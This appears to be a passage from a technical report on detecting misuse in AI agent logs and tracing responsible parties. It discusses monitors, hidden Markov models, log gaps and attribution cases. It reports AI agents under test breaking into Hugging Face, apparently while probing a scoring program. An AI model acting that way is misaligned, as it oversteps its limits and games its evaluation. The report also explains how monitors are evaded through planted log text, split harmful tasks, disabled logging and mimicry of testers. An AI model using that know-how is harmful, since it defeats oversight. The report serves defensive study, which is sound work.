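Both methods assume that one account carries out the attack. The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues published in 2026 applies selected memory across accounts by storing each cluster's most suspicious sessions for a language model to read. With ten times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, it caught 81 to 87 percent of campaigns and wrongly interrupted 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one session at a time caught 75 percent at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the clustering monitor caught 66 percent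 and the single-session monitor 55 percent, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent.

### Judging a sequence as it grows

Stopping an attack in progress requires a judgement after each step. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues developed a sequential monitor that rereads all the subtasks so far whenever a new one arrives, and estimates whether together they serve a harmful goal. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful tasks broken into subtasks that look harmless. The agent tasks have three to thirteen subtasks each, and people checked the breakdowns. Mixing in unrelated harmless subtasks made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

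Pramod and colleagues extended this work in 2026. They turned the subtasks into full agent traces with tool calls, added traces of hijacked agents, and tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 traces. The table gives the AUC of four set-ups that used the same model, Gemma 4.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it judges | Split requests | Hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 |
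| Sequence, by content | Everything so far | The purpose of the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Sequence, by action | Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Extract and evaluate | Everything so far | Quotations that a first model call picks out | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The content monitor did well on split requests but no better than chance on hijacked agents. The harmless traces in the hijacking test also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them. A monitor can tell harmless traces from hijacked ones by judging what the agent did, but it will flag both if it reacts to the planted text.

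With most of the models tested, action monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider may want to know about such requests, but it would be wrong to report them as an attack under way.

One Gemma model wrote all the agent messages and tool results in these traces, so real logs may be less tidy. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the main tests with monitors from other model families.

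Rereading a growing log after every call takes far more tokens than reading it once at the end. If each call takes up 500 tokens, reading a 40-call trace once takes 20,000 tokens, and rereading it after every call takes 410,000. For a 4,000-call trace, a single reading takes 2 million tokens and rereading after every call takes about 4 billion.

Providers can reduce this computation by storing and reusing the results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt. This works well for a log that only grows at the end, but in a ranked memory, a new entry near the top shifts everything below it, which must then be processed again. On average, only 44 percent of the ordered memory in CSTM-Bench stayed reusable from one message to the next, so a small memory may save less computation than its size suggests.

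### Summaries of summaries

Hierarchical summarisation shortens the log instead of selecting parts of it. A model summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. Anthropic proposed the method for monitoring computer use, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A thousand sessions of 10,000 tokens each contain 10 million tokens, far more than Sonnet 4.6 can read at once, but summaries of 200 tokens each would fit easily.

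*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the method with two Claude models as monitors of a Claude agent. The method worked better than asking the monitor to reason step by step, and the improvement was larger for the newer monitor. But across nine agents, monitoring success rates on computer-use tasks were typically only 65 to 85 percent, which the paper describes as too low for monitoring to be the only safeguard.

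The first summary is the weak point because it is written before it's clear which details will matter. For example, "The user asked for a summary of a configuration file and emailed it" might be accurate but omit the address that would connect the session to another. If each of an attack's four key details has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving, all four survive only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Keeping file names, addresses and account identifiers in separate fields would prevent some of these losses. Each summary should also link to the original log entries so an investigator can check them before acting on the report.

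### Log text that influences the reader

All these designs put text from the log into another model's prompt, and an attacker may have written some of that text. An entry might falsely claim the activity was an authorised exercise, or contain instructions for whoever reviews the log. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench include such messages, and a model that drops an alarm because of one misses the attack.

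Azarafrooz argues that the full-log reader is especially exposed, because joining sessions can join pieces of an instruction that are harmless separately. He considers the selected-memory reader safe from this but doesn't measure it separately. His reasoning is doubtful, because the program selects unusual messages, and a message to a reviewer would be unusual in a customer-support log, for example.

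Brown and colleagues tested their own monitor over two months. Six testers with full access to its workings tried several kinds of attack, including text meant to sway the model that reads the clusters. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions that used such text, or 82 percent. The 18 percent it missed are a good reason not to close a case on a model's verdict alone, or to let any log entry cancel an alarm.

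### Comparison and combination with hidden Markov models

An HMM that uses only the types of tool calls as observations is unaffected by persuasive text in the logs, but an attacker can still change which calls the agent makes.

A language model needs less data to set up than an HMM because it can start with a written policy, but it still needs labelled cases to set an alarm threshold and measure its errors.

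A language model needs far more computation than the small three-state HMM. For 10,000 sessions of 40 calls each, the HMM needs about 5 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second. At 500 tokens per call, a language model would have to process 200 million tokens to read the same sessions once.

A language model has an advantage in explanation because it can describe the suspected plan in ordinary words and quote the entries that support it. The description may be wrong, and it isn't a reliable account of how the model reached its verdict, so an investigator should check the quoted entries. An HMM gives a probability for each stage at each call, which anyone with the same parameters can reproduce. But an investigator can't tell from "73 percent exfiltration" what was stolen or why the send was improper.

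Neither method gives trustworthy probabilities automatically. An HMM's arithmetic is exact, but its result depends heavily on how common the analyst assumes attacks to be. To interpret a language model's score of 8 out of 10, an analyst has to know how often attack calls and harmless calls receive that score, since it doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of an attack. If 30 percent of attack calls and 1 percent of harmless calls score 8, the score multiplies the odds of an attack by 30.

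This suggests one way to combine the methods. The language model labels each call, and the labels serve as the HMM's observations. In the five-call example with rare attacks, a score of 8 on the last call would raise the probability of an attack from 1.0 percent to about 23 percent. The labels would also simplify a design such as ChainWatch, because an HMM with five labels and seven states, including one for ordinary work, would need 35 emission probabilities instead of well over a thousand values.

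The language model should label each call without rereading the whole session. Otherwise one suspicious message could raise the score of every later call, and the HMM would count the same evidence many times. The analyst also has to avoid counting a send twice, once as a type of call and again because the language model gave it a high score for being a send. Measuring the scores separately for each type of call would prevent this.

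Alternatively, the HMM could screen the log and pass only the suspicious stretches to a language model. The forward-backward algorithm can use a later send to raise the probability that an earlier read was part of an attack, so the excerpt would include both. Unlike the ranked memory in CSTM-Bench, the excerpt would also keep the calls in order. But the language model couldn't recover an attack that the HMM had missed, so the screen would need a low threshold. Neither CSTM-Bench nor the tests by Pramod and colleagues include an HMM, so they provide no evidence on whether either combination would outperform a language model alone.

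## Where the models' assumptions fail for AI agents

A hidden Markov model (HMM) will output a probability for any log, even one that breaks the model's assumptions. AI agents break several of these assumptions because they remember what they have done, repeat failed calls, change when a vendor updates them and divide work among sub-agents. An attacker may also influence which steps reach the log. Most of these problems can be fixed, but the fixes require more data or computing time, or reduce the model's ability to detect attacks.

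### Plans and memory

An HMM assumes that the next stage of an attack depends only on the current one. But the usual agent works from a growing text log of its past actions and observations, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes, so a password it read fifty calls ago can still affect its next call. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) writes the agent's memory as

mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ, aₜ, yₜ₊₁),

where mₜ is the memory at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and yₜ₊₁ is the tool's output or error message. The agent chooses each action from its memory and the descriptions of its tools. An analyst who knew the whole memory could ignore the earlier steps, but the attack stage is only a crude summary of that memory.

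The three-state HMM (ordinary work, reconnaissance and exfiltration) shows the resulting error. Suppose an investigator is certain that a session is in reconnaissance, and the agent then reads ten files. Because reads are typical of ordinary work, the forward recursion lowers the probability of an attack from 100 percent to 1.6 percent. This drop is reasonable if the attacker has given up, but if the agent found a password during reconnaissance, it still has the password after the ten reads and could still use it.

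One fix is to add the important fact to the state, so that "ordinary work after reading a secret" is separate from "ordinary work". Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor similarly tracked the most sensitive data an agent had accessed. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so adding five facts to a three-state model would give it 96 states and 9,216 transition probabilities instead of nine, although many of these would be zero. The analyst also has to decide in advance which facts matter.

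A more general repair is a second-order model, in which the next state depends on the last two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* decides whether traces need one by using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the traces, k is the number of free parameters, and the subscripts give the order of the model. A positive result favours the first-order model. With three states, the second-order model has 18 free transition probabilities instead of 6, so it is preferred only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 12 nats. With seven states, it has 294 instead of 42 and must improve the log-likelihood by more than 252 nats.

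This test rejected the first-order model on all 15 sets of synthetic traces with second-order memory. A second test, which compared only how many steps successful runs took, never rejected it. A model can therefore reproduce the length of runs while misrepresenting how each step depends on earlier ones. All the traces came from known mathematical processes, so the results don't show whether real agents need a second-order model.

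The test also assumes that the analyst can see the states. Even when the hidden stages form a first-order chain, the tool calls they produce generally do not, so an analyst who applied the test directly to tool calls could reject a correct HMM. A fair test would compare a first-order and a second-order HMM fitted to the same calls.

Some agent memory persists between sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes memory within a task from memory an agent carries from one task to the next. An HMM that starts every session with the same initial probabilities does not account for a plan the agent stored the day before. The analyst could start each session with the final probabilities of the previous one, but this also carries over any false suspicion, and it requires knowing which sessions share a memory.

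### Retries and errors

The second assumption is that each call depends only on the stage that produced it. When a call fails, however, an agent usually tries again, so one failure can produce a run of nearly identical calls. Suppose an engineer's agent reads a file and emails a summary to a colleague, but the mail server doesn't respond and the agent tries three more times. The small HMM gives these probabilities:

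| Call | Probability of an attack state |
|---|---|
| Read | 0.9% |
| Send | 3.6% |
| Send, first retry | 11.4% |
| Send, second retry | 34.8% |
| Send, third retry | 71.0% |

The agent was trying to send one message, but the model treats it as four pieces of evidence.

The simplest fix is to merge a failed call with its exact repeats, which would leave the probability at 3.6 percent. But a run of failures can also be an attack, such as an attempt to guess a password. Each guess has different arguments, so an analyst can tell guessing from retrying with a full log, but may not be able to with only tool names and times.

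Alternatively, the emission probabilities can depend on the previous call as well as the stage. This increases the emission table from 9 entries to 27 in the small HMM, and from 35 to 175 in the design with seven states and five language-model labels.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* instead gives retries and errors their own states, alongside planning and ordinary tool calls. But rare states provide little data, so estimates for them are imprecise. For one simulated agent design, the estimated chance that a run would go directly from the retry state to success was 3.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 9.2 percent.

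### Updated models and tools

An HMM's probabilities are supposed to stay fixed, but vendors often update models and tools. Suppose an update makes an agent more cautious, so that it lists folders more often before reading. During ordinary work, listings rise from 20 to 40 percent of calls and reads fall from 70 to 50 percent. With the log-likelihood ratios used earlier for the cumulative-sum rule, an ordinary call now subtracts 0.07 nats on average instead of 0.36. A threshold of 13.8, meant to allow at most one false alarm per million ordinary calls, would now produce roughly one per 1,500.

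If the log contains the model's version and a hash of each tool's description, the analyst can estimate separate probabilities for each version. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* similarly recommends dividing the traces into segments when its tests reject a single fixed model. But the analyst has few traces of a new version right after each release, so the detector is least reliable when behaviour has just changed.

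The analyst could also re-estimate the probabilities continuously and give recent calls more weight. This works even when a vendor doesn't announce an update. But the model may gradually learn to treat an attacker's behaviour as ordinary work.

Attackers' behaviour changes too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's full report on its 832 banned accounts, compares the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for user accounts on a system, became 8.9 percent more common, while developing tools such as malware became 12 percent less common. These changes are modest, and updating the attack model yearly might be enough to keep up with them. But the report gives no figures on the order of attackers' steps, so it can't show whether the transition probabilities also changed.

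### Sub-agents that work at the same time

An HMM requires events to be in a single order, which may not exist when sub-agents work in parallel. Suppose one sub-agent lists two folders and reads a file while another sends two messages. For this same work, the small HMM gives a 52.5 percent chance of ending in an attack state if the log puts the first sub-agent's calls first, and a 15.8 percent chance if it puts the two sends first.

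The analyst could average the result over every order consistent with the record. There are only ten such orders for these two sub-agents, but there would be 756,756 for three sub-agents with five calls each, so the analyst would need to sample orders for a larger log.

Building a separate sequence for each sub-agent avoids the problem, but it can miss an attack whose steps an operator has divided among the sub-agents, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. A model could instead track the stages of all the sub-agents jointly, but with three stages and ten sub-agents, there would be 59,049 combinations and the transition matrix would have about 3.5 billion entries.

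A compromise that takes less computation is to assume one shared stage for the whole operation. The model multiplies the emission probabilities of all calls within, say, one second and applies the transition matrix once per second. This discards the order of calls within each second, including whether a read came before a send. Recording the source of each call's data in a log field would restore the most important part of that order, because a message that contains text from a file was sent after the file was read, regardless of the timestamps.

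### Gaps that carry evidence

When a call is missing from the log, the usual method applies the transition probabilities for that step and skips the emission probabilities. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) gives the conditions under which an analyst may ignore how the gaps arose. The most important is that whether an observation is missing must not depend on its value or on the hidden state.

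Medical trials often violate this condition. *State dependent missingness in hidden Markov models* gives the example of patients who leave a study after reacting badly to a drug, which makes the drug look better than it is. Attack logs can have the same bias, because attackers have a reason to disable monitoring or work where there is none. Guru and colleagues found the ATT&CK technique Impair Defenses in 54.9 percent of the 832 accounts. This technique covers interference with security tools, including those that keep logs. The figure doesn't show how many attackers tried to disable logging specifically, or how many succeeded.

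Suppose attack steps go unrecorded with probability 0.7 and ordinary steps with probability 0.1. A known gap is then seven times as likely during an attack, and three independent gaps favour an attack by

(0.7 / 0.1)³ = 343 to 1.

If one session in a thousand is an attack, the three gaps alone raise the probability of an attack from 0.1 percent to about 26 percent. A model that treats gaps as random leaves the probability at 0.1 percent.

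But if gaps in the log are evidence of an attack, recorded calls must be evidence against one. An attack step is logged with probability 0.3 and an ordinary step with probability 0.9, so each recorded call favours ordinary work by 3 to 1, whatever the call contains. The table shows the combined evidence for a session that is either entirely an attack or entirely ordinary.

| Known gaps | Recorded calls | Evidence from presence and absence |
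|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 343 to 1 for an attack |
| 3 | 3 | 12.7 to 1 for an attack |
| 3 | 5 | 1.4 to 1 for an attack |
| 3 | 10 | 172 to 1 against an attack |

The evidence is balanced when about 36 percent of the calls are missing. Quoting the figure of 343 to 1 for a session with ten recorded calls would be badly wrong. If the attack might occupy only part of the session, an HMM's treatment of each gap has to depend on which stages were likely at that moment.

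Speekenbrink and Visser (2021), in *Ignorable and non-ignorable missing data in hidden Markov models*, derive the correction. Let uⱼ be the probability that a call in stage j goes unrecorded. The forward recursion multiplies the prediction for stage j by uⱼ at a gap and by (1 − uⱼ)bⱼ(o) at a recorded call o. If uⱼ is the same for every stage, the factors uⱼ and (1 − uⱼ) cancel, which is why skipping the update is correct for random gaps.

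In the earlier session of list, list, read, gap, send, the standard method raises the probability of an attack state from 8.6 to 10.0 percent at the gap. With the correction, the gap raises it from 0.8 to 16.5 percent. The final probability is still lower with the correction, at 13.2 percent instead of 25.0, because the four recorded calls are evidence against an attack.

Speekenbrink and Visser tested the correction on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 sequences of 50 steps. Observations went missing with probability 0.05, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on which of three hidden states produced them. The correction raised the share of states the model recovered from 53.13 to 62.86 percent. When every state had the same 25 percent chance of a gap, the models with and without the correction estimated the parameters about equally well, so the correction did little harm when it was unnecessary.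 Both models began training from the true parameter values, which a real analyst would not know.

Speekenbrink and Visser found that a correction based only on the stage gave biased results when the gaps actually depended on time, but a model that allowed for both causes did not. If a company's logging fails one Tuesday, the gaps shouldn't make every session that day look like an attack. Gaps from a single failure also aren't independent. If a crashed logging program loses three calls, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the ratio of 343 to 1 is far too high.

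A log may also stop for good. *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (Neal, 2024) handles such dropout and other non-random gaps. An agent's log could end because the session finished, the program crashed or the work moved somewhere without logging, and each cause has its own probability under each of the two hypotheses.

The hardest part is finding the right values of uⱼ. An organisation can run test attacks and count the missing steps, but real attackers may hide more or fewer steps than its testers do. If attack steps go missing with probability 0.3, three gaps favour an attack by only 27 to 1. If the probability is 0.1, the same as for ordinary work, the gaps provide no evidence.

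### Gaps that leave no trace

An analyst can use a gap in the log as evidence only if something reveals it, such as a jump in the host's sequence numbers, a request without a result, a parent ID that refers to a missing call, or an effect in the victim's log that no recorded call explains. Sequence numbers reveal a gap only if the host assigns them before the point where records get lost. If the logging program numbers the calls it receives, a call that never reaches it leaves no jump.

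*Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (Perets, Kozdoba and Mannor, 2022) measures the error caused by treating an incomplete record as complete. In one test with 20 percent of the observations missing, the distance between the true and estimated transition matrices was 1.6 out of a maximum of 2.

If each step is recorded independently with probability p, the transition matrix between recorded steps is

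Tᵣ = pT[I − (1 − p)T]⁻¹,

where T is the true transition matrix and I is the identity matrix. In the small HMM, an attack has a 2 percent chance of starting at each call and, once under way, a 5 percent chance of ending. If half of the calls are missing, these chances appear to be 3.7 and 9.3 percent per recorded call. The same log would fit a complete record of faster-changing activity equally well. More logs of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right, so the analyst needs the recording rate or the true number of calls. The model provider's count of requested tool calls might supply the latter.

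Perets and colleagues built a method that repeatedly samples possible gap locations, hidden states and model parameters. Given the correct omission probabilities, it estimated the transitions as well as a method that was given the gap locations. Computing time is a small obstacle, since the most demanding test, with 1,000 sequences of 100 steps, took an estimated eight minutes. Gaps are often clustered, which is a bigger obstacle. As the missing observations became more clustered, ignoring the gaps eventually worked slightly better than the new method, so the method may be poorly suited to logs with outages. The researchers mention cyberattacks as an application, but they tested the method on artificial chains and on one based on the grammar of English sentences.

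### Stages that the log can't distinguish

Even a complete and accurate log may not distinguish two hidden states if both produce the same observations. Statisticians study this problem as identifiability. A model is identifiable if an analyst who knew the exact probability of every possible log could work out the model's parameters.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) distinguishes strict from generic identifiability. A model is strictly identifiable if different parameters always produce different probabilities for the data. Analysts usually ignore differences that come only from swapping the names of the states. A model is generically identifiable if exceptions exist but parameters chosen at random have zero probability of being one.

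HMMs are generically identifiable. Allman and colleagues prove that for r hidden states and κ types of observation, the probabilities of all sequences of 2k + 1 consecutive observations are enough, provided that

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The small HMM has three states and three types of call, so k = 1 satisfies the condition and sequences of three calls are enough. For seven states and five labels, k must be 2, which means sequences of five calls.

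The theorem doesn't guarantee that an investigator can identify the stages from a five-call log, because it concerns exact probabilities, which would take unlimited data to learn. It also assumes that the investigator knows the number of states and that the process has settled into a steady pattern. Agent sessions usually start with ordinary work, so they may end before a steady pattern emerges.

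The rarity of the exceptions is also less reassuring in security than in other fields. Two states of a biological process are unlikely to have exactly the same probabilities by accident, but an intruder has a good reason to act like an authorised tester. Allman and colleagues point out that when two classes in a mixture produce identical observations, the data determine only their combined share. If testers and intruders produce identical logs and together make up 3 percent of sessions, the logs fit 3 percent testers and no intruders as well as they fit 3 percent intruders and no testers.

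### Authorised testers and intruders

Bayes' rule proves that a longer log doesn't help in this case. Let T mean that an authorised tester produced the log L, and let U mean that an intruder did. Then

P(T | L) / P(U | L) = [P(L | T) / P(L | U)] × [P(T) / P(U)].

If testers and intruders are equally likely to produce any given log L, then P(L | T) = P(L | U). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so reading the log doesn't change the odds, even if it contains a million calls.

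The proof doesn't depend on the HMM, so the same limit applies to a language model that reads the same log, even if it explains its verdict well.

In practice, testers and intruders probably differ a little. Testers may stay within an agreed list of targets, for example, or stop on an agreed date. But small differences take many calls to detect. If the average call provides 0.001 nats of evidence, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about ln(100) / 0.001 ≈ 4,600 calls. A more detailed log might reveal larger differences, but it would intrude more on privacy.

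When the log doesn't clearly distinguish a tester from an intruder, the investigator needs facts from outside it, such as whether the target's owner authorised the test. Suppose 95 percent of testers can provide an authorisation that the owner confirms, while 1 percent of intruders trick the owner into confirming one. If testers and intruders were equally likely at first, a confirmed authorisation raises the probability of a tester to 99 percent, and the lack of one raises the probability of an intruder to about 95 percent. This evidence is stronger than thousands of calls that differ only slightly between the two groups, but obtaining it takes time, and an authorised tester can still attack systems outside the agreement.

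Anthropic uses this kind of evidence for activities that both attackers and defenders carry out. According to Guru and colleagues, it routes the riskier activities through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive security workers keep using its models for that work.

### The techniques of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues provide some evidence that a list of techniques reveals little about an attacker. They found 482 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques across the 832 accounts, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques an account used was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in risk scores.

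GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from 13 of the 14 tactics and received the maximum score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the operators orchestrated those techniques.

Individual techniques were somewhat more informative. The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But they made up only 6.5 percent of the sample, so an alarm based on lateral movement would miss most of the others.

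The study's selection of accounts weakens these conclusions. The study includes only banned accounts with enough detail, and more active accounts probably left more detail, so the median of 16 may be too high for malicious accounts in general.

Selection can also hide a relationship between breadth and risk. Breadth and risk would be unrelated in a population with four equally common types of malicious account: broad and high-risk, broad and lower-risk, narrow and high-risk, and narrow and lower-risk. If the provider caught every type except the last, the correlation among the accounts it caught would be −0.5. Selection could likewise have reduced a stronger correlation among all malicious accounts to the 0.27 found among banned accounts, but the study can't measure this effect.

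The other weakness is that Anthropic itself designed the risk score. The score adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly even without a known victim. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. They report no comparison with an independent measure such as financial damage. The score also uses Anthropic's own threat intelligence, so a campaign that its investigators studied closely, such as GTG-1002, might score higher partly because they knew more about it.

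The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The study's data can't show whether the order of steps would identify dangerous actors better than the number of techniques does. The 13,873 recorded actions average 16.7 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that the data include each technique only once per account. Testing whether the order of calls reveals orchestration would require the original traces, along with traces from authorised testers who used the same techniques.

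## From a linked campaign to a responsible party

A high similarity score may link two sessions, but to identify who is responsible for the campaign, an investigator has to make several further inferences, each with its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence | Errors that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to account | The provider's session logs, matched to what the victim saw | The match picks out a stranger's session |
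| Account to operator | Payment details, network addresses, the language and content of prompts | A thief has the key, many customers share the account, or planted text has hijacked the agent |
| Operator to group | Shared servers, prompts, tools and aliases | Unrelated people use the same public tools or the same reseller |
| Group to state | Targets, working hours, employers | The operators work for themselves or a private client, or imitate another group |

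The uncertainty accumulates from step to step. Suppose an investigator is 95, 90, 80 and 70 percent sure of the four steps, each time assuming that the earlier ones are right. The chance that the whole chain is right is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48,

which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

An investigator can sometimes attribute a campaign to a sponsor without first identifying the operators. Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to a state-sponsored group without publicly naming any operator. An investigator can also identify operators and still not know whom they work for. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, two of whom it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Their automated system collected foreign military and government material that matched state intelligence priorities, but the intrusions they carried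 out by hand were all against victims in China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no agency behind it.

### Two logs of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them, so there was no human misuser to find. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how the evidence in such an incident is split between organisations. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. Nobody knew where the attack had come from until the two companies connected their investigations.

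According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

The table shows what each kind of log can settle in a case like this.

| Question | Victim's log | Developer's log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder reach? | The systems, files and accounts involved | Only what appears in the agents' tool results |
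| Is the intruder still inside? | Yes, if the activity continues | Only whether the test is still running |
| Which model and which test? | Usually nothing | The model, session and task |
| Why did it happen? | Guesses based on the targets | The instructions and the agents' written reasoning |

The developer's log matters most for the last question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face could hardly have inferred this from its own logs. An analyst with only those logs would probably have suspected criminals or a foreign state.

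OpenAI ran the agents, but this doesn't mean anyone there wanted the attack. Investigators should therefore state separately who ran an agent and whether anyone intended the harm.

### Tracing an agent with planted markers

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol, which they published in May 2026 and later revised, for connecting the two kinds of log more quickly. It involves five parties: the agent, the operator who deployed it, the victim, an authority such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, and the vendor that hosts the agent's language model. The authority can see only the agent's outside actions, and the vendor only its model calls and the account behind them. The protocol has four steps:

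1. The authority puts a marker in material that the agent will read, such as a reply to one of its messages.
2. It notes when the agent read the material, and sends the marker and a narrow time window to vendors.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and either acts on them itself or returns them to the authority.

The search takes place inside the vendor, so the authority doesn't see other customers' sessions.

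The simplest marker is a unique string, such as an invented reference code. In the experiments, an exact search found every code that reached the model. The other type is a combination of content properties, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic. Each property is common by itself, so the authority secretly draws k of them from a longer list. The vendor runs a classifier over the sessions, and a session matches if it contains at least m of the k properties.

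The researchers measured recall on marked examples and the false-positive rate on unmarked ones. These are their results for five properties:

| Setting | Properties required | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Public web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Agent attempting hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The false-positive rate for conversations comes from 180,000 unmarked examples, but the rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so a single false match changes it by 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length, which may have raised recall in those two settings.

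Even the lowest of these false-positive rates would produce many wrong matches. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window and one belongs to the agent, about 150 innocent conversations would match, so any one match would have less than a 1 percent chance of being the right one. If the errors are independent, also requiring a match on a second marker with freshly drawn properties would reduce the 150 to about two and still find the agent's conversation 93 percent of the time (0.964²). But a conversation that happens to contain many of the listed properties is more likely than others to match twice, so the real number of wrong matches would be higher.

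Recall fell, steeply in some tests, when the researchers simulated operators who tried to avoid tracing. They ran all the experiments offline, without a vendor's live logs. The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the language model on their own machines.

Even a correct match identifies only an account. Chocron and colleagues define the operator as the party that holds the account, but the account holder is not always the person using it.

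### When the account holder is a victim

Software identifies itself to a model provider with an API key, a secret string that shows which customer to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model under that customer's account.

Anthropic found that several criminal groups had stolen API keys from its customers during intrusions. It suspects the groups are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity platform.

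For those three weeks, the attackers sent requests through an account that carried the victim's payment details and company name. The evidence that normally connects an account to its operator therefore pointed to the wrong party. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one of three things a thief gains from a stolen key, along with its resale value and computing at someone else's expense. A provider that investigated no further than the account could ban the victim, or even report it to the police.

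The best way to check for a stolen API key is to compare the provider's log with the customer's own. If the provider received a request that none of the customer's systems sent, someone else probably has the key. Sudden changes in network address, language or tools are weaker evidence, since a new employee could cause them too. If the customer and the thief are both using the key during the same period, the investigator also has to separate their calls.

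An account can also have many users. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on pox viruses to an account that a reseller was using to relay messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The reseller was responsible for providing the access, but treating all the messages as one person's work would have wrongly combined unrelated activity into a single campaign.

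Anthropic's case for a single ShinyHunters operation is weaker than its account of the stolen key. Anthropic acknowledges that the affiliates seem to have separate tools and ways of working, but concludes from their approaches and objectives that they belong to the same operation. Many extortion gangs steal credentials, copy customer data and demand payment, so shared servers or a stolen key passed between affiliates would be stronger evidence.

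### The accounts attributed to Alibaba

Anthropic's largest attribution concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The total number of accounts was higher, since one pool alone contained nearly 5,000.

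At the peak, an account averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, which a busy programming agent might also produce. But each request contained the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), this prompt allowed Anthropic to attribute all the activity to one coordinated effort. The traffic also moved quickly to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

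This is good evidence that the requests belong to one campaign, because unrelated customers are unlikely to write the same unusual instruction. But it doesn't identify the company behind the campaign. Membership of the second pool doesn't either, because some of its accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic attributes the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence, and says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure for building models. Prompts about a company's private systems could be strong evidence of who wrote them, but the case study describes the infrastructure work only in general terms.

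Anthropic's figures also changed over the summer. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. A Reuters story carried by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, says these took place between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, at more than 2 million a day. Either the campaign grew sharply, or Anthropic later attributed more traffic to it.

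Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. On 8 September, two days before Anthropic published its report, the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against several Chinese developers. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about those accusations either. The agencies' accusations may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

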